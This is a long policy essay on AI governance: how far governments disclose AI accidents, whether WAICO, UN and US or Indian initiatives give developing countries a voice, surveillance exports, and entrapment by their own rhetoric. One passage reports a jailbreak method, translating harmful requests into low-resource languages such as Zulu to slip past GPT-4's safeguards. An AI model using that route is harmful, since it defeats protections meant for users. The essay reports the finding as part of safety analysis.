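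On this subject the Pentagon has so far behaved rather like the censoring government in the example. Giving its silence more credit because the United States holds elections would be the same mistake as believing a ministry because of the country it belongs to. The silence also helps Iran, whose ambassador told the UN Security Council in November that weaponised AI increases the risk of civilian casualties. The United States has published no findings it could use to answer him.

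The American public already knows a good deal because officials talked to reporters, who published what they learned, and former officials criticised the targeting system by name. An Iranian or Chinese official who did the same would run a far greater risk. These accounts are less complete than an official report and may be wrong about the AI, but people can compare them with whatever the Pentagon eventually says.

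In the Netherlands, such outside pressure eventually worked. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to choose which childcare benefit claims to investigate, based on nationality among other factors. The authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, gave some of them files with most of the text blacked out, and told parliament less than it knew. Journalists and two persistent members of parliament uncovered the facts over several years. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the authority in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Many families had lost their savings or homes by then, so openness helped them little, but other countries could learn what had gone wrong.

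### Evidence that would separate the two kinds of government

A government's past denials are the most direct evidence, if someone else has established the truth. Suppose independent investigators show that AI caused serious harm in five cases in one country, and its government had denied four of them. At the invented rates, a censoring government would produce that record about 41 percent of the time and an open government about 3 percent, so even a few cases can be informative. But investigators can rarely establish the truth where censorship is strict, and the cases that do emerge may be the ones too public to deny.

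Comparing the same product across countries would avoid part of that problem. If hospitals in Kenya, Germany and China used the same diagnostic model on similar patients, and the Chinese hospitals reported a tenth as many errors as the others, underreporting would be the most likely explanation once researchers had ruled out better training and a narrower definition of "error".

What a government admits also matters. China would look much more like the open government if a ministry published an account of a death caused by a police or military AI system, named the office responsible and released the system's logs. The Pentagon could likewise improve its record by publishing its findings on Minab, including what Maven recommended and who checked it. In either country, reports that blame only foreign suppliers or small private firms would be weaker evidence of openness.

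Listeners can also look at what happens to people who report problems. If the nurse in Chengdu could tell a journalist about the wrong dose and keep her job, a ministry's later statement that the system was safe would be more credible, because she and others had been free to contradict it.

Researchers could cheaply test whether language models censor reports of AI accidents by adapting Liu and colleagues' method. They could ask each model to summarise an invented news report in which a driverless taxi injures a child, changing only the city and whether a private company or the police owned the taxi. If Chinese models left out the injury or the owner mainly when the police owned the taxi in a Chinese city, that would show that the political controls on the models extend to AI accidents. Accurate summaries of every version would suggest that the controls do not cover accidents, though a ministry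 might still withhold its own records.

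## Whether the new initiatives give developing countries more say

Few developing countries have laboratories that could check a foreign government's account of an AI accident, and even fewer have had much say in which risks such laboratories look for. China, India, the United States and the UN all offer them something, from training places to a vote. How much these offers improve developing countries' position depends partly on how weak it was before.

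### How many countries were left out

The best-known count of countries' participation in AI initiatives is in the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by an advisory body that António Guterres had set up. The body checked which countries were parties to seven non-UN initiatives. These included the AI principles of the G20 and of the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Seven countries were parties to all seven, while 118 countries, about three in five UN members and mostly in the Global South, were parties to none.

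The sample of initiatives partly explains the result. One was a statement by ministers of the Group of Seven, so no country outside that group could have been a party to all of them. Another was the Council of Europe's drafting group for an AI treaty, which Lesotho was unlikely to join. The advisory body also left out the most widely supported texts, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. Nearly every country had accepted those, so including any of them would have brought the figure of 118 close to zero. The figure counts countries missing from the groups that moved first, which does not mean they had no voice anywhere.

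This measure also gives every signature equal weight. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda get the same credit for signing the Bletchley Declaration as Britain, which called the meeting and chose the guests.

China is not one of the 118, because it signed both the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration. But most of the 37 governments on WAICO's August list, including those of Laos, Lesotho, Togo and Zambia, appear to have been parties to none of the seven initiatives, so a seat at WAICO in Shanghai would be a real change for them.

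Summit declarations have also gained more signatories. Twenty-eight countries signed at Bletchley, and more than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, though that is still fewer than half of the world's governments.

Scientific advice on AI risk has broadened too. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a report by more than 100 independent experts, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries with nominees when the first full edition came out in January 2025. The UN's scientific panel has eight African members out of 40, according to the list in IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

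| Countries | Members of the UN panel | Share of the panel | Rough share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10 | 25% | 5–6% |
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 19% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 8% |
| United States and Canada | 3 | 7.5% | 5% |
| China | 2 | 5% | 17% |
| South Asia | 2 | 5% | 24% |
| Southeast Asia | 2 | 5% | 9% |

Africa and Latin America have about as many members on the panel as their populations would suggest. South Asia is underrepresented, with one Indian and one Pakistani for about two billion people. Population isn't the only fair basis for choosing scientists, though, and the panel's rules allow no more than two members of any nationality, which limits India and China in particular. The membership list doesn't show where the experts live or whether they know much about poorer people in their own countries.

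Still, experts applied to the panel through an open call, and not all of those chosen are government loyalists. The members include Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate whom a Philippine court convicted of cyber libel in 2020. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the list, saying that the Russian member had close links to state institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Mexico's representative praised the "solid balance" of regions and levels of technological development.

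Computing power is much more concentrated than committee seats. In 2025 the Oxford researchers Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu found data centres where outside customers could rent specialised AI chips in only about 32 countries, with almost none in Africa or South America. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 percent of them. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch had tracked, and China about 15 percent. Epoch thought it had tracked only a fraction of the world's total, so those shares are rough, and both counts are now more than a year old. But most developing countries would still have very little computing power even if the figures were far off.

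### Four things an excluded country might want

Many men from Lesotho have worked in South Africa's gold mines and come home with silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust. Suppose Lesotho's health ministry suspects that a popular AI system for reading chest X-rays confuses silicosis with tuberculosis. The ministry might want any of four things.

- **A seat** would let its delegate attend, and perhaps vote, when an international body sets standards for medical AI.
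- **Influence over the agenda** would get silicosis discussed at all.
- **Resources**, such as engineers, computers and money, would let Lesotho test the system or adapt another one.
- **Information about risk** would tell the ministry that a hospital in Zambia had already noticed the same error.

A country can have one of these without the others, and the sponsors differ a good deal in which of the four they offer.

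| Sponsor | Seat | Agenda | Resources | Information about risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | A vote in WAICO for each member | China devised the organisation; the Council will elect its chair | Training, regional centres and weather warnings, promised over five years | Sharing of best practice, but no known duty to report accidents |
| United States | None | American companies propose what to export | AI systems for sale | Test results that companies and government laboratories publish |
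| India | An invitation to the 2026 summit | India, as host | Digital identity software and voluntary sharing of AI tools | Voluntary sharing of safety tools |
| United Nations | A place in the Global Dialogue for every member state | Co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia | A proposed fund | A public report every year |

### Who drafts, and what a co-sponsor agrees to

WAICO's formal rules are fairly generous to small members. Each gets a vote, and the agreement requires "due regard to equitable geographical distribution" in the choice of the Council's chair. Magliveras explains that members' contributions will follow the Universal Postal Union's classes, which include an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council can also consider ability to pay. Lesotho should therefore pay little, and this won't reduce its voting power as it would in the IMF.

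But whoever writes the draft has a great deal of influence before the vote. Magliveras calls WAICO a project "devised and so far executed by one state", and its secretariat, which will probably prepare most of the Council's papers, is in Shanghai. After the signing in July, Ludovika, a Hungarian university publication, noted that the founding text was still not public. The governments that signed had presumably read it, but journalists and citizens in those countries could not have commented on the wording beforehand. Outsiders also cannot tell whether Kenya or Brazil changed a single article, which China could settle by publishing the earlier drafts.

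The UN shares this work more openly. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the resolution that created the scientific panel, and El Salvador and Estonia co-chair the Global Dialogue. Pairing a European government with a Latin American one means no great power controls the draft, though it does not guarantee that small African states get what they want.

Some evidence also suggests that developing countries can influence what the panel studies. When the General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, China's representative asked them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and in November the panel published a brief on the subject. This may show Chinese influence, but the G77 had wanted the same thing for years, and a panel with eight African members might have chosen the topic anyway. The brief also does more than repeat China's position. According to UNIN's *Thematic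 Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, it found that numbers for computing and training "tell only part of the story", and that countries can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models themselves.

Chinese officials often cite the more than 140 co-sponsors of their 2024 resolution as a sign of support. Co-sponsoring is weak evidence that a country agrees with a resolution, and even weaker evidence that it had influence over it. A delegation can add its name after others have finished negotiating, without taking on any obligation. It may do so because it likes one paragraph, wants a favour on another resolution, or is following its regional group. China and the United States supported each other's AI resolutions in 2024 without anyone concluding that they agreed about AI. China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors of the American resolution in March, and the United States supported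 the Chinese one in July.

Comparing drafts would be a better test of a country's influence than checking whether it signed, because a signature doesn't show whether the country changed the text. For example, if Zambia had proposed a paragraph on copper-mine safety and the final text had kept it even though China disliked it, Zambia would have had influence.

The American AI export programme gives developing countries a different kind of leverage. Under Trump's July 2025 order, groups of companies propose packages of AI technology and name the countries they hope to sell to. The buyer has no part in designing the programme, but it can refuse the package or ask Huawei for a better price. For a large market such as Indonesia, this leverage may be worth more than a vote in a new organisation, but a small one such as Lesotho has far less to bargain with.

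### Promised and delivered resources

China's offer of 5,000 training places over five years would give each of the G77's more than 130 members fewer than 40 places if shared equally, or seven or eight a year. Even that few could matter in a ministry with only two people who understand AI. The value of the training would depend on who chooses the trainees and the syllabus, because a regulator could learn how to test an X-ray system for errors or could spend two weeks touring Chinese companies.

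Xi also promised AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, among them the African Union, the Arab League and the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States. Some of this was already under way. Basu mentions a centre in Shanghai for the BRICS countries, which opened in January 2025, and another with Laos. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Veronika Blablová describes WAICO as mostly a "container" for activities that China was already carrying out with individual countries. She adds that it isn't clear whether the announcements will lead to concrete projects. Xi made his promises less than five months ago and gave himself five years, so it is too early to say whether he will keep them.

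The United States has a longer record, which includes a large reversal. In July 2025, ten months after the Biden administration launched its partnership for inclusive AI, the Trump administration closed USAID, the aid agency that had paid for much of America's work on digital development abroad. The remaining work is mainly commercial, and its terms can change quickly. Blablová cites brief export licences for foreign access to models made by Anthropic, an American AI company, as one reason China might look like the steadier partner. A hospital in Maseru that relied on an American model would need to know it could still use the model next year.

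India has given less money than either, but Ethiopia and the Philippines run national identity schemes on MOSIP, open-source software that a university institute in Bangalore developed. The software isn't AI, but it shows that a country can share technology and let others run it. In 2023 India also announced a fund for digital infrastructure in the Global South, starting with $25 million. Its large programme of subsidised AI chips is only for Indian companies and researchers.

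The UN has almost no computing equipment to offer. Guterres has called for a global fund for AI capacity with a target of $3 billion, which would be much larger than the other public offers if it were financed. Even then, equipment alone might not help much. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told UN News (2026) that the benefits of AI go to places that already have institutions, skills and data. He warned that in other places, AI can leave communities dependent on systems built without them in mind.

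### Chinese open-weight models

China's most valuable contribution may be the open-weight models that companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek release, which WAICO had nothing to do with. A university in Dakar can adapt these models without joining an organization or asking Beijing for permission. It still needs computers, but small models run on a good laptop.

Other countries already build on American and Chinese models. AI Singapore, a national research programme, makes a family of models called SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages. It built earlier versions on American models and switched to Alibaba's Qwen for one version in late 2025. A Chilean-led team chose Meta's Llama, an American open-weight model, as the base for Latam-GPT. Developers in both regions can choose between American and Chinese suppliers, a choice most governments don't have with chips.

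In the CEIAS collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero argues that China hopes to weaken its American rivals by making open models the global default. She points out that this strategy also hurts the companies that release the models, because it is difficult to charge much for something anyone can download. Users in poorer countries benefit while the models are free, but a company that makes no money from its models may eventually stop giving them away.

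A free model can also carry its developer's political restrictions, as the Ugandan chatbot seems to have done. Some users can remove them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained a DeepSeek model to answer questions that the original avoided. But Perplexity had engineers, a large set of test questions and experts on Chinese censorship. A provincial school board that installs the original model probably has none of these and may never notice the restrictions. Blablová thinks Chinese norms are more likely to spread through infrastructure and models than through documents.

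Safety is also a concern. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western ones. She adds that WAICO could make AI safer worldwide by encouraging more rigorous testing and wider use of strong safety standards. If WAICO's members asked for these measures and Chinese companies complied, that would be good evidence that the organisation gave members influence as well as products.

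Open models are a real benefit to developing countries, but mainly as a resource. A Senegalese teacher who downloads Qwen gets no say in how Alibaba trains the next version, but she can modify the one she has, which she may find more useful.

### Information about risk

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's reports are free, so Lesotho's health ministry can read them on the same day as the US government. That is a considerable improvement on 2022, when neither existed. But the UN panel's job is to analyse existing research, so if nobody has studied X-ray software in Lesotho, the panel will have little to tell the ministry about it. At the launch of the panel's first report in July 2026, the United Nations said that governments are making decisions on evidence that does not necessarily "reflect local realities".

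The panel's November brief reports that people can get around AI safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and got past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, 79 percent of the time. Developers have since improved their models, but a test in English would not have revealed the problem. The brief recommends that native speakers help write safety tests. A country that writes its own tests gains information and depends less on other people's lists of what can go wrong.

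None of the sponsors does much about accidents. WAICO is supposed to "collectively address" AI risks, but the functions Magliveras lists do not include a duty to tell other members when a system fails. American companies and government testers publish much about what models can do, though they choose what to release. Kenya has somewhat better access than most because it belongs to the international network of government AI testing institutes, which the United States launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with Kenya as the only African member.

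### Exports of surveillance technology

Some AI resources can give a government more power and its people less say. The main evidence on where such technology goes is *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), in which the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and a colleague recorded 1,636 deals by companies exporting AI to 136 countries. Chinese companies made 201 deals involving facial recognition, and American companies made 128.

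The economists compared these deals with trade in other advanced technologies and with the buyers' political systems. They found that China's lead was larger in facial recognition than in other advanced technologies. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to buy facial recognition from China, but they showed no such preference for American AI or for other advanced Chinese products. These governments were also more likely to buy Chinese facial recognition in years of domestic unrest, and their political institutions tended to get worse at about the same time.

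This pattern is worrying, and it is hard to explain by price alone, because low prices would appeal to governments in quiet years as much as in troubled ones. But it doesn't prove that the cameras caused the decline. A government frightened by protests may buy cameras, jail editors and postpone elections together, and it might jail the editors and postpone the elections even without the cameras. The economists also counted deals rather than cameras in use, and they could count only deals that had been made public.

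Their separate study of China, *AI-tocracy* (2023), gives some support to a causal explanation. Local governments there bought more facial recognition technology after protests, and protests then became less likely in places that had bought it, even when other conditions favoured protest. It is uncertain whether the same would happen in a country with fewer police and a less reliable electricity supply. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on opponents, which Huawei denied. Zambians voted out that government two years later.

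Countries other than China also supply surveillance technology. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023) traced computer vision papers to later patents and found that the work of most institutions and countries fed mainly into surveillance. It cites earlier reports that China and the United States are the leading suppliers and that liberal democracies are among the main users. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) likewise points to an international market that extends well beyond authoritarian states. A rule against buying from China would therefore stop only some of the harm, while a rule requiring police to get a judge's permission before searching for a face would apply to cameras from every supplier.

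Sales of surveillance cameras complicate claims of exclusion because they look like success in official statistics. The buying country gains equipment, training and a closer partnership, and its minister may say in Geneva that the digital divide has narrowed. But the protesters whom the cameras identify lose some of the little influence they had.

### Why governments work with rival sponsors

Cina Lawson, Togo's digital minister, signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July 2026, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In 2020, during the pandemic, her ministry had worked with American academics and the charity GiveDirectly to find people who needed emergency cash. They used satellite images to find the poorest districts and phone records to find the poorest people there. Togo evidently did not see the American project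 as a reason to refuse the Chinese organisation, and it is hard to see why it should have.

Basu finds that developing countries are wary of ideological disputes and deal with China, the EU and the United States according to what each offers. He adds that many see some merit in both China's state-centred approach and human rights safeguards. KrASIA's *Xi dabbles in AI diplomacy at Shanghai forum with Thai, Cambodian PMs* reported that the prime ministers of Thailand and Cambodia both came to Shanghai to hear Xi. Only Cambodia was on WAICO's list in August. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the American-launched testing network.

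Using several suppliers gives a small country some protection against any one of them, but the suppliers can make this difficult. In May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would run a national AI system on Huawei chips. Washington had warned a few days earlier that using those chips might break American export rules. Her office withdrew the remarks within about a day, and the trade ministry said the government had not endorsed the project. Fourteen months later Malaysia signed the WAICO agreement. Malaysia apparently found it easier to join a Chinese-led organisation than to use Chinese chips, perhaps because Washington was more concerned about the chips.

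These choices suggest that neither Togo nor Malaysia thinks any one sponsor will give it everything it needs. They are poor evidence that either country accepts China's views on censorship or America's on markets. In *Can Multilateralism's Legitimacy Crisis Be Fixed with More Representation?*, Marta Fernández (2026) argues that governments are more likely to follow rules they helped to make, and that the United States would achieve more by engaging with the Global South's demands for reform than by discouraging alternatives such as new institutions. Her argument also applies to Beijing. If WAICO's smaller members find that they can vote on China's drafts but not replace them, they may look elsewhere, as they have before.

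## Whether governments become bound by their own language of inclusion

WAICO's smaller members could also try holding China to its public statements. A Kenyan delegate could agree with Xi Jinping that the organisation answers the Global South's call, and then ask whether China will tell the other members when a Chinese AI system injures someone. Her request might have some effect even if Xi was insincere, because a government that has publicly praised a principle may be embarrassed to refuse a request based on it.

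### How public words can trap a government

In *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies*, the political theorist Jon Elster (2000) compared the assemblies that wrote the American constitution of 1787 and the French one of 1791. IFILNOVA, a philosophy institute in Lisbon, quotes his claim that even "purely self-interested" speakers may have to "substitute the language of impartial argument for the language of self-interest". Elster calls this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". A delegate from a small state can't expect others to give small states equal votes just because he comes from one. He has to argue that equal votes are fair, and he may have to accept the same argument when it helps somebody else. Elster also thought that listeners become suspicious when an impartial argument fits the speaker's interests too perfectly, so a speaker who wants to be believed may have to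 give something up.

The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig, in *The Community Trap*, used a similar idea to explain why the European Union agreed to admit former communist countries. Of the twelve members in the early 1990s, only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted to commit early to admitting them. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland stood to lose farm subsidies and regional aid, and France feared that Germany would gain influence. The applicants couldn't force the members to admit them, since most of them did 40 to 65 percent of their trade with the EU, while their region accounted for about 5 percent of the members' external trade. But western European leaders had said for decades that their community was open to all European democracies. The applicants and their supporters kept quoting this, and the reluctant governments couldn't openly refuse without suggesting that they had never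 meant it. The EU opened the accession process with ten countries in March 1998, and all ten had joined by 2007.

Schimmelfennig calls it rhetorical entrapment when a government must act on a principle because going back on its public statements would do it too much harm. The process has four steps.

1. A government publicly commits itself to a principle, sincerely or not.
2. It wants the approval of an audience that accepts the principle.
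3. Somebody asks it to apply the principle to a particular case, and exposes the inconsistency if it refuses.
4. Refusing would cost it more, in reputation or in something else it wants, than complying.

A government can be bound by its own language of inclusion without changing its mind. Schimmelfennig says the process silences opponents without persuading them. They can try to avoid being bound by playing down the principle, reinterpreting it, denying that it applies to the case or citing a competing one. This is harder if the principle is clear and they have already used it against others.

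He acknowledges that he had no direct proof that concern for reputation drove the decision. His main sign of entrapment is that nobody objected, but governments keep quiet for other reasons too. More recent work suggests a smaller effect. The Loop's *The geopolitical turn in enlargement discourse* finds that the rhetorical trap strengthens the commitment of those already inclined to admit countries such as Ukraine, but doesn't convert sceptics. Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024), in *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, debate whether established theories of enlargement still hold after Russia's 2022 invasion.

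The EU's members also shared institutions and, broadly, values. China and the governments it wants to impress have much less in common, so a case involving rivals is a better guide.

### The Helsinki Final Act

On 1 August 1975 the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and every European state except Albania and Andorra signed the Helsinki Final Act. Soviet leaders wanted the West to recognise Europe's post-war borders, and in return they accepted passages on human rights, family reunification and the exchange of information. Pap (2025), in *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process*, recalls that the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, thought some of these passages would make so little difference that the Soviets could write them "in Swahili". Many dissidents at first saw the conference as a Western surrender.

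In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a small group in Moscow began recording Soviet violations of the Helsinki Final Act. The following January, dissidents in Czechoslovakia issued Charter 77, which listed promises their government had made at Helsinki and in two UN human rights treaties, and described how it was breaking them.

In *The Helsinki Effect*, Thomas (2001) argues that the Final Act's human rights norms contributed directly to the end of communist rule. In his account, they changed what East and West negotiated about and gave opposition groups a common platform. The signatories met again in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna to review how well they were keeping their promises. Pap reports that after Jimmy Carter became president, American diplomats began naming individual victims publicly at these meetings instead of raising their cases in private.

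Historians have since doubted how much the words achieved. A Soviet court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp, and the last members of his group disbanded it in 1982. Pap cites the historian Douglas Selvage, who used secret police files to show that the authorities had crushed organised dissent across most of the bloc by 1980–82. Selvage found that any restraint they showed came from their governments' need for Western economic help and arms control agreements. If he is right, governments that went back on their words risked mainly financial and military losses, and embarrassment alone might have achieved little.

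Richardson-Little, Dietz and Mark, in *New Perspectives on Socialism and Human Rights in East Central Europe*, dispute the idea that Western norms slipped into the East at Helsinki. By the 1960s, lawyers in the Soviet bloc had their own theory, which presented socialism as the highest form of human rights. All the socialist states of Europe ratified the two UN treaties between 1970 and 1975, before Britain, France or the United States. Dissidents could therefore quote socialist promises as well as Western ones. This weakens Thomas's case that Helsinki in particular was important. But if anything it supports the general idea of entrapment, since these governments had made more promises of their own than he allows.

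Albania, a rough comparison, stayed out of the Helsinki process partly because its rulers thought their hold on the country depended on isolation. Yet one-party rule collapsed there too, only about a year after it did in Czechoslovakia. Economic failure and Mikhail Gorbachev's refusal to send in troops probably mattered more than the Final Act. Helsinki gave dissidents a text to quote and foreign allies who kept quoting it, but change took almost fifteen years, and the text didn't keep Orlov out of prison.

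According to Pap, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, an American civil rights organisation, also cited the human rights commitments that the United States was promoting abroad to demand action on racial discrimination at home. A Western government that holds China to its statements about inclusion should expect Kenya to hold that Western government to its own statements.

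### The UNESCO dispute over news

A similar attempt at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and educational agency, went badly. In the 1970s four Western news agencies, Associated Press, United Press International, Reuters and Agence France-Presse, supplied much of the foreign news in developing countries. A newspaper reader in Nairobi might learn about events in Tanzania from a report edited in London. Developing countries asked for a New World Information and Communication Order that would give them more control over how news about them was gathered and distributed.

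Their complaint about the imbalance was largely correct, but many of the governments making it owned or censored newspapers at home. In 1976 the Soviet Union, seeing an opportunity, backed a draft UNESCO declaration that would have made states responsible for the international activities of the media under their jurisdiction, giving them a reason to control reporters. Western governments objected, and UNESCO left this clause out of the declaration it adopted in 1978.

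UNESCO also asked a sixteen-member commission, led by the Irish statesman Seán MacBride, to study the problem. Its 1980 report, *Many Voices, One World*, accepted the complaint and applied its principle to governments as well as to news agencies. The commission wanted developing countries to have stronger news agencies and cheaper communications. It also called for an end to censorship, said foreign correspondents should be able to talk to opposition groups, and warned against licensing journalists. One member, Sergei Losev, who ran the Soviet news agency TASS, added a comment that censorship was a matter for each country's own laws. This was an appeal to a competing principle, one of the escapes on Schimmelfennig's list.

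In Belgrade in 1980, UNESCO's members endorsed the new information order in general terms that included freedom of the press. They also set up a programme to help poorer countries build their media, but gave it little money. They did not create anything like the Helsinki review meetings, so a government that had voted for press freedom did not have to explain itself if it then closed a newspaper.

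American publishers and broadcasters campaigned against the new order, which they called an excuse for censorship. The Reagan administration announced in December 1983 that the United States would leave UNESCO, and the country left at the end of 1984. It had provided about a quarter of the agency's budget. The dispute over news was only one of the administration's reasons, as it also complained of political bias and bad management. Britain left a year after the United States. By the end of the decade UNESCO had largely abandoned the new order, and the big news agencies still dominated foreign news.

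MacBride's commission had made the right sort of demand. But the governments it addressed cared mostly about one another's approval and suffered almost no consequences for ignoring the demand. Their censorship also gave Western governments a convenient reason to do little about the imbalance. It is hard to say whether the United States could have achieved more by staying in UNESCO, though it certainly had less influence over its members after it left.

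### What China has to lose

Comparing the two disputes suggests that a demand also needs the kind of support the Helsinki promises had. Those promises were specific enough that people could check, for example, whether a family waiting for an exit visa had received one. Governments met regularly to review them, private citizens collected the evidence, and the Soviet Union wanted trade and arms control from the countries that complained. UNESCO's new order had almost none of these advantages.

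China's promises of AI training places are easy to check by counting, but a commitment to "extensive consultation", which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists among the principles in WAICO's founding agreement, is much harder to verify. WAICO's Council is to hold a plenary session every year, which members could use to review these promises. The UN's Global Dialogue may not last long enough for such reviews. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that it has a mandate for only one more session, in May 2027, while the scientific panel has three years.

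China does want something from its audience. Veronika Blablová suggests in the CEIAS collection that WAICO may help it build "a standing constituency for its UN positions". China also wants praise. Xinhua reported that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said at the opening in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading international institution for AI. China would find it harder to cite such praise if the same leaders were asking why it had ignored their requests.

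Most WAICO members need China far more than it needs any one of them, so Lesotho would be unwise to press it alone. The countries that wanted to join the EU were also weak, but they had Germany and Britain on their side. Brazil, Indonesia or South Africa could do the same for weaker members of WAICO. All three are founding members, and China would be embarrassed to lose them.

Signatories may have the most influence before they ratify. Magliveras warns that WAICO's future will be "in the balance" if few countries ratify or join, so a large signatory can reasonably ask for assurances. The Council also has not yet written its rules of procedure or financial regulations. A member can threaten to leave, but Article 17 requires at least a year's notice, and the member would still owe its unpaid contributions.

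### Requests that would test sincerity

A useful request is specific, follows from what the government has already said, and would require it to give something up. Training places are a poor test because they also bring China goodwill and customers, so members would learn more from these four requests.

| Request to WAICO | A serious answer | A likely evasion |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent experts** | An open call for applicants, who publish their findings without the Council's approval | Each government sends officials from its own ministries |
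| **Published dissent** | The Council publishes drafts, votes and minority opinions, and Chinese experts are free to sign the minority opinions | The Council publishes only what everyone agreed |
| **Incident reporting** | Every member reports serious accidents by a fixed deadline, including those in police forces and state hospitals | Members share "best practice", or report only foreign products |
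| **Equal votes in practice** | Any member can put an item on the agenda and call a vote after a set period | The chair keeps seeking consensus indefinitely |

None of these would require a new treaty. The Council can create subsidiary bodies, so it could set up an expert group at its first session. Members can already outvote China on paper, but only after "every effort" to reach consensus has failed. Unless the rules of procedure set a time limit, a government that expects to lose could keep asking for more talks. If China lost a vote and respected the result, that would be the best evidence of its sincerity.

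A refusal would be less conclusive. China might reject a reporting rule because the draft was bad, or because the United States would not accept the same duty. Members could test this by offering a narrower version, perhaps covering only AI products that one member had supplied to another. If China refused that too, they would have good reason to doubt that it wanted to share information about risk.

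Similar requests would test other governments. Kenya could ask the United States to promise foreign hospitals a year's notice before cutting off their access to an American model. Bangladesh could ask India, which presents itself as a voice of the Global South, to let researchers from poorer countries use some of its subsidised AI chips. WAICO's members could ask Russia to report its own failures under the "balanced rules" that its regional communications body has praised.

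### Requests and answers since 2023

Developing countries had one clear success when the G77 held governments to a promise to set up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. Governments had made that promise in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024, and both bodies now exist. Tanner and colleagues describe the dialogue's July 2026 session in Geneva as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN members alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. A forum limited to governments would probably have had different priorities.

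The American response shows how easily a government can back away from inclusive language. Donald Trump did not feel bound by what his predecessor had sponsored at the UN. His administration voted against the panel's members but still sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to speak in Geneva. Elections make it easier for a democracy to escape a promise, though they also let voters punish a government for breaking one.

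China has agreed to at least one request to apply a principle of its own, though the principle did not concern inclusion. Its 2023 initiative called for AI to remain under human control. In May 2024 an American official urged China and Russia to promise, as the United States, Britain and France had done, that humans would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need for human control over that decision. China may have had its own reasons to agree, and the statement did not provide for inspections. But it suggests that Beijing can accept a narrow request from a rival when it gives up little by doing so.

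Requests for openness have had less success. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reports that many officials and technology leaders in Geneva were wary of building on Chinese open models whose developers haven't disclosed their training data. A spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington said AI "is not the exclusive domain of any single major country". A delegate could fairly reply that other countries then need to know what is in the models. Most leading American developers don't publish their training data either, so she should ask them for it too.

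In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, gave outsiders another opening when it invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. A laboratory in Nairobi, for example, could offer a test of whether models leave out accidents that involve the police. The academy would be making a real concession if it used the test and published the results for Chinese models.

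WAICO has had little chance to answer anyone, since its agreement was not yet in force in early November 2026. No government in these cases accepted more criticism at home because of what it had said abroad about inclusion.

### When inclusion means only states

China can reply that it promised inclusion to countries, not to campaigners or critics. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-speech organisation, writes in the CEIAS collection that Beijing's "true multilateralism" favours government-controlled UN processes over those in which other groups take part. WAICO's rules fit his description. According to SESEC, the Council may grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations, which leaves no obvious place for a Kenyan digital rights group.

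This reply doesn't help China against requests that states make for themselves. If Zambia wants accident reports, an item on the agenda or a vote by a fixed date, it is asking for what sovereign equality is supposed to give it. The reply also conflicts with China's 2023 initiative, which invited "civil organizations, and individuals" to take part in governing AI. Members could quote that line when they ask for independent experts.

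The reply is much stronger against requests about dissent. At Helsinki the Soviet Union could cite the principle of non-intervention, but it had also signed a principle on human rights, and French diplomats had insisted that the two carried equal weight. WAICO's stated purposes include safe and ethical AI, but they contain no comparable promise that people may criticise their governments, so nobody can hold China to one.

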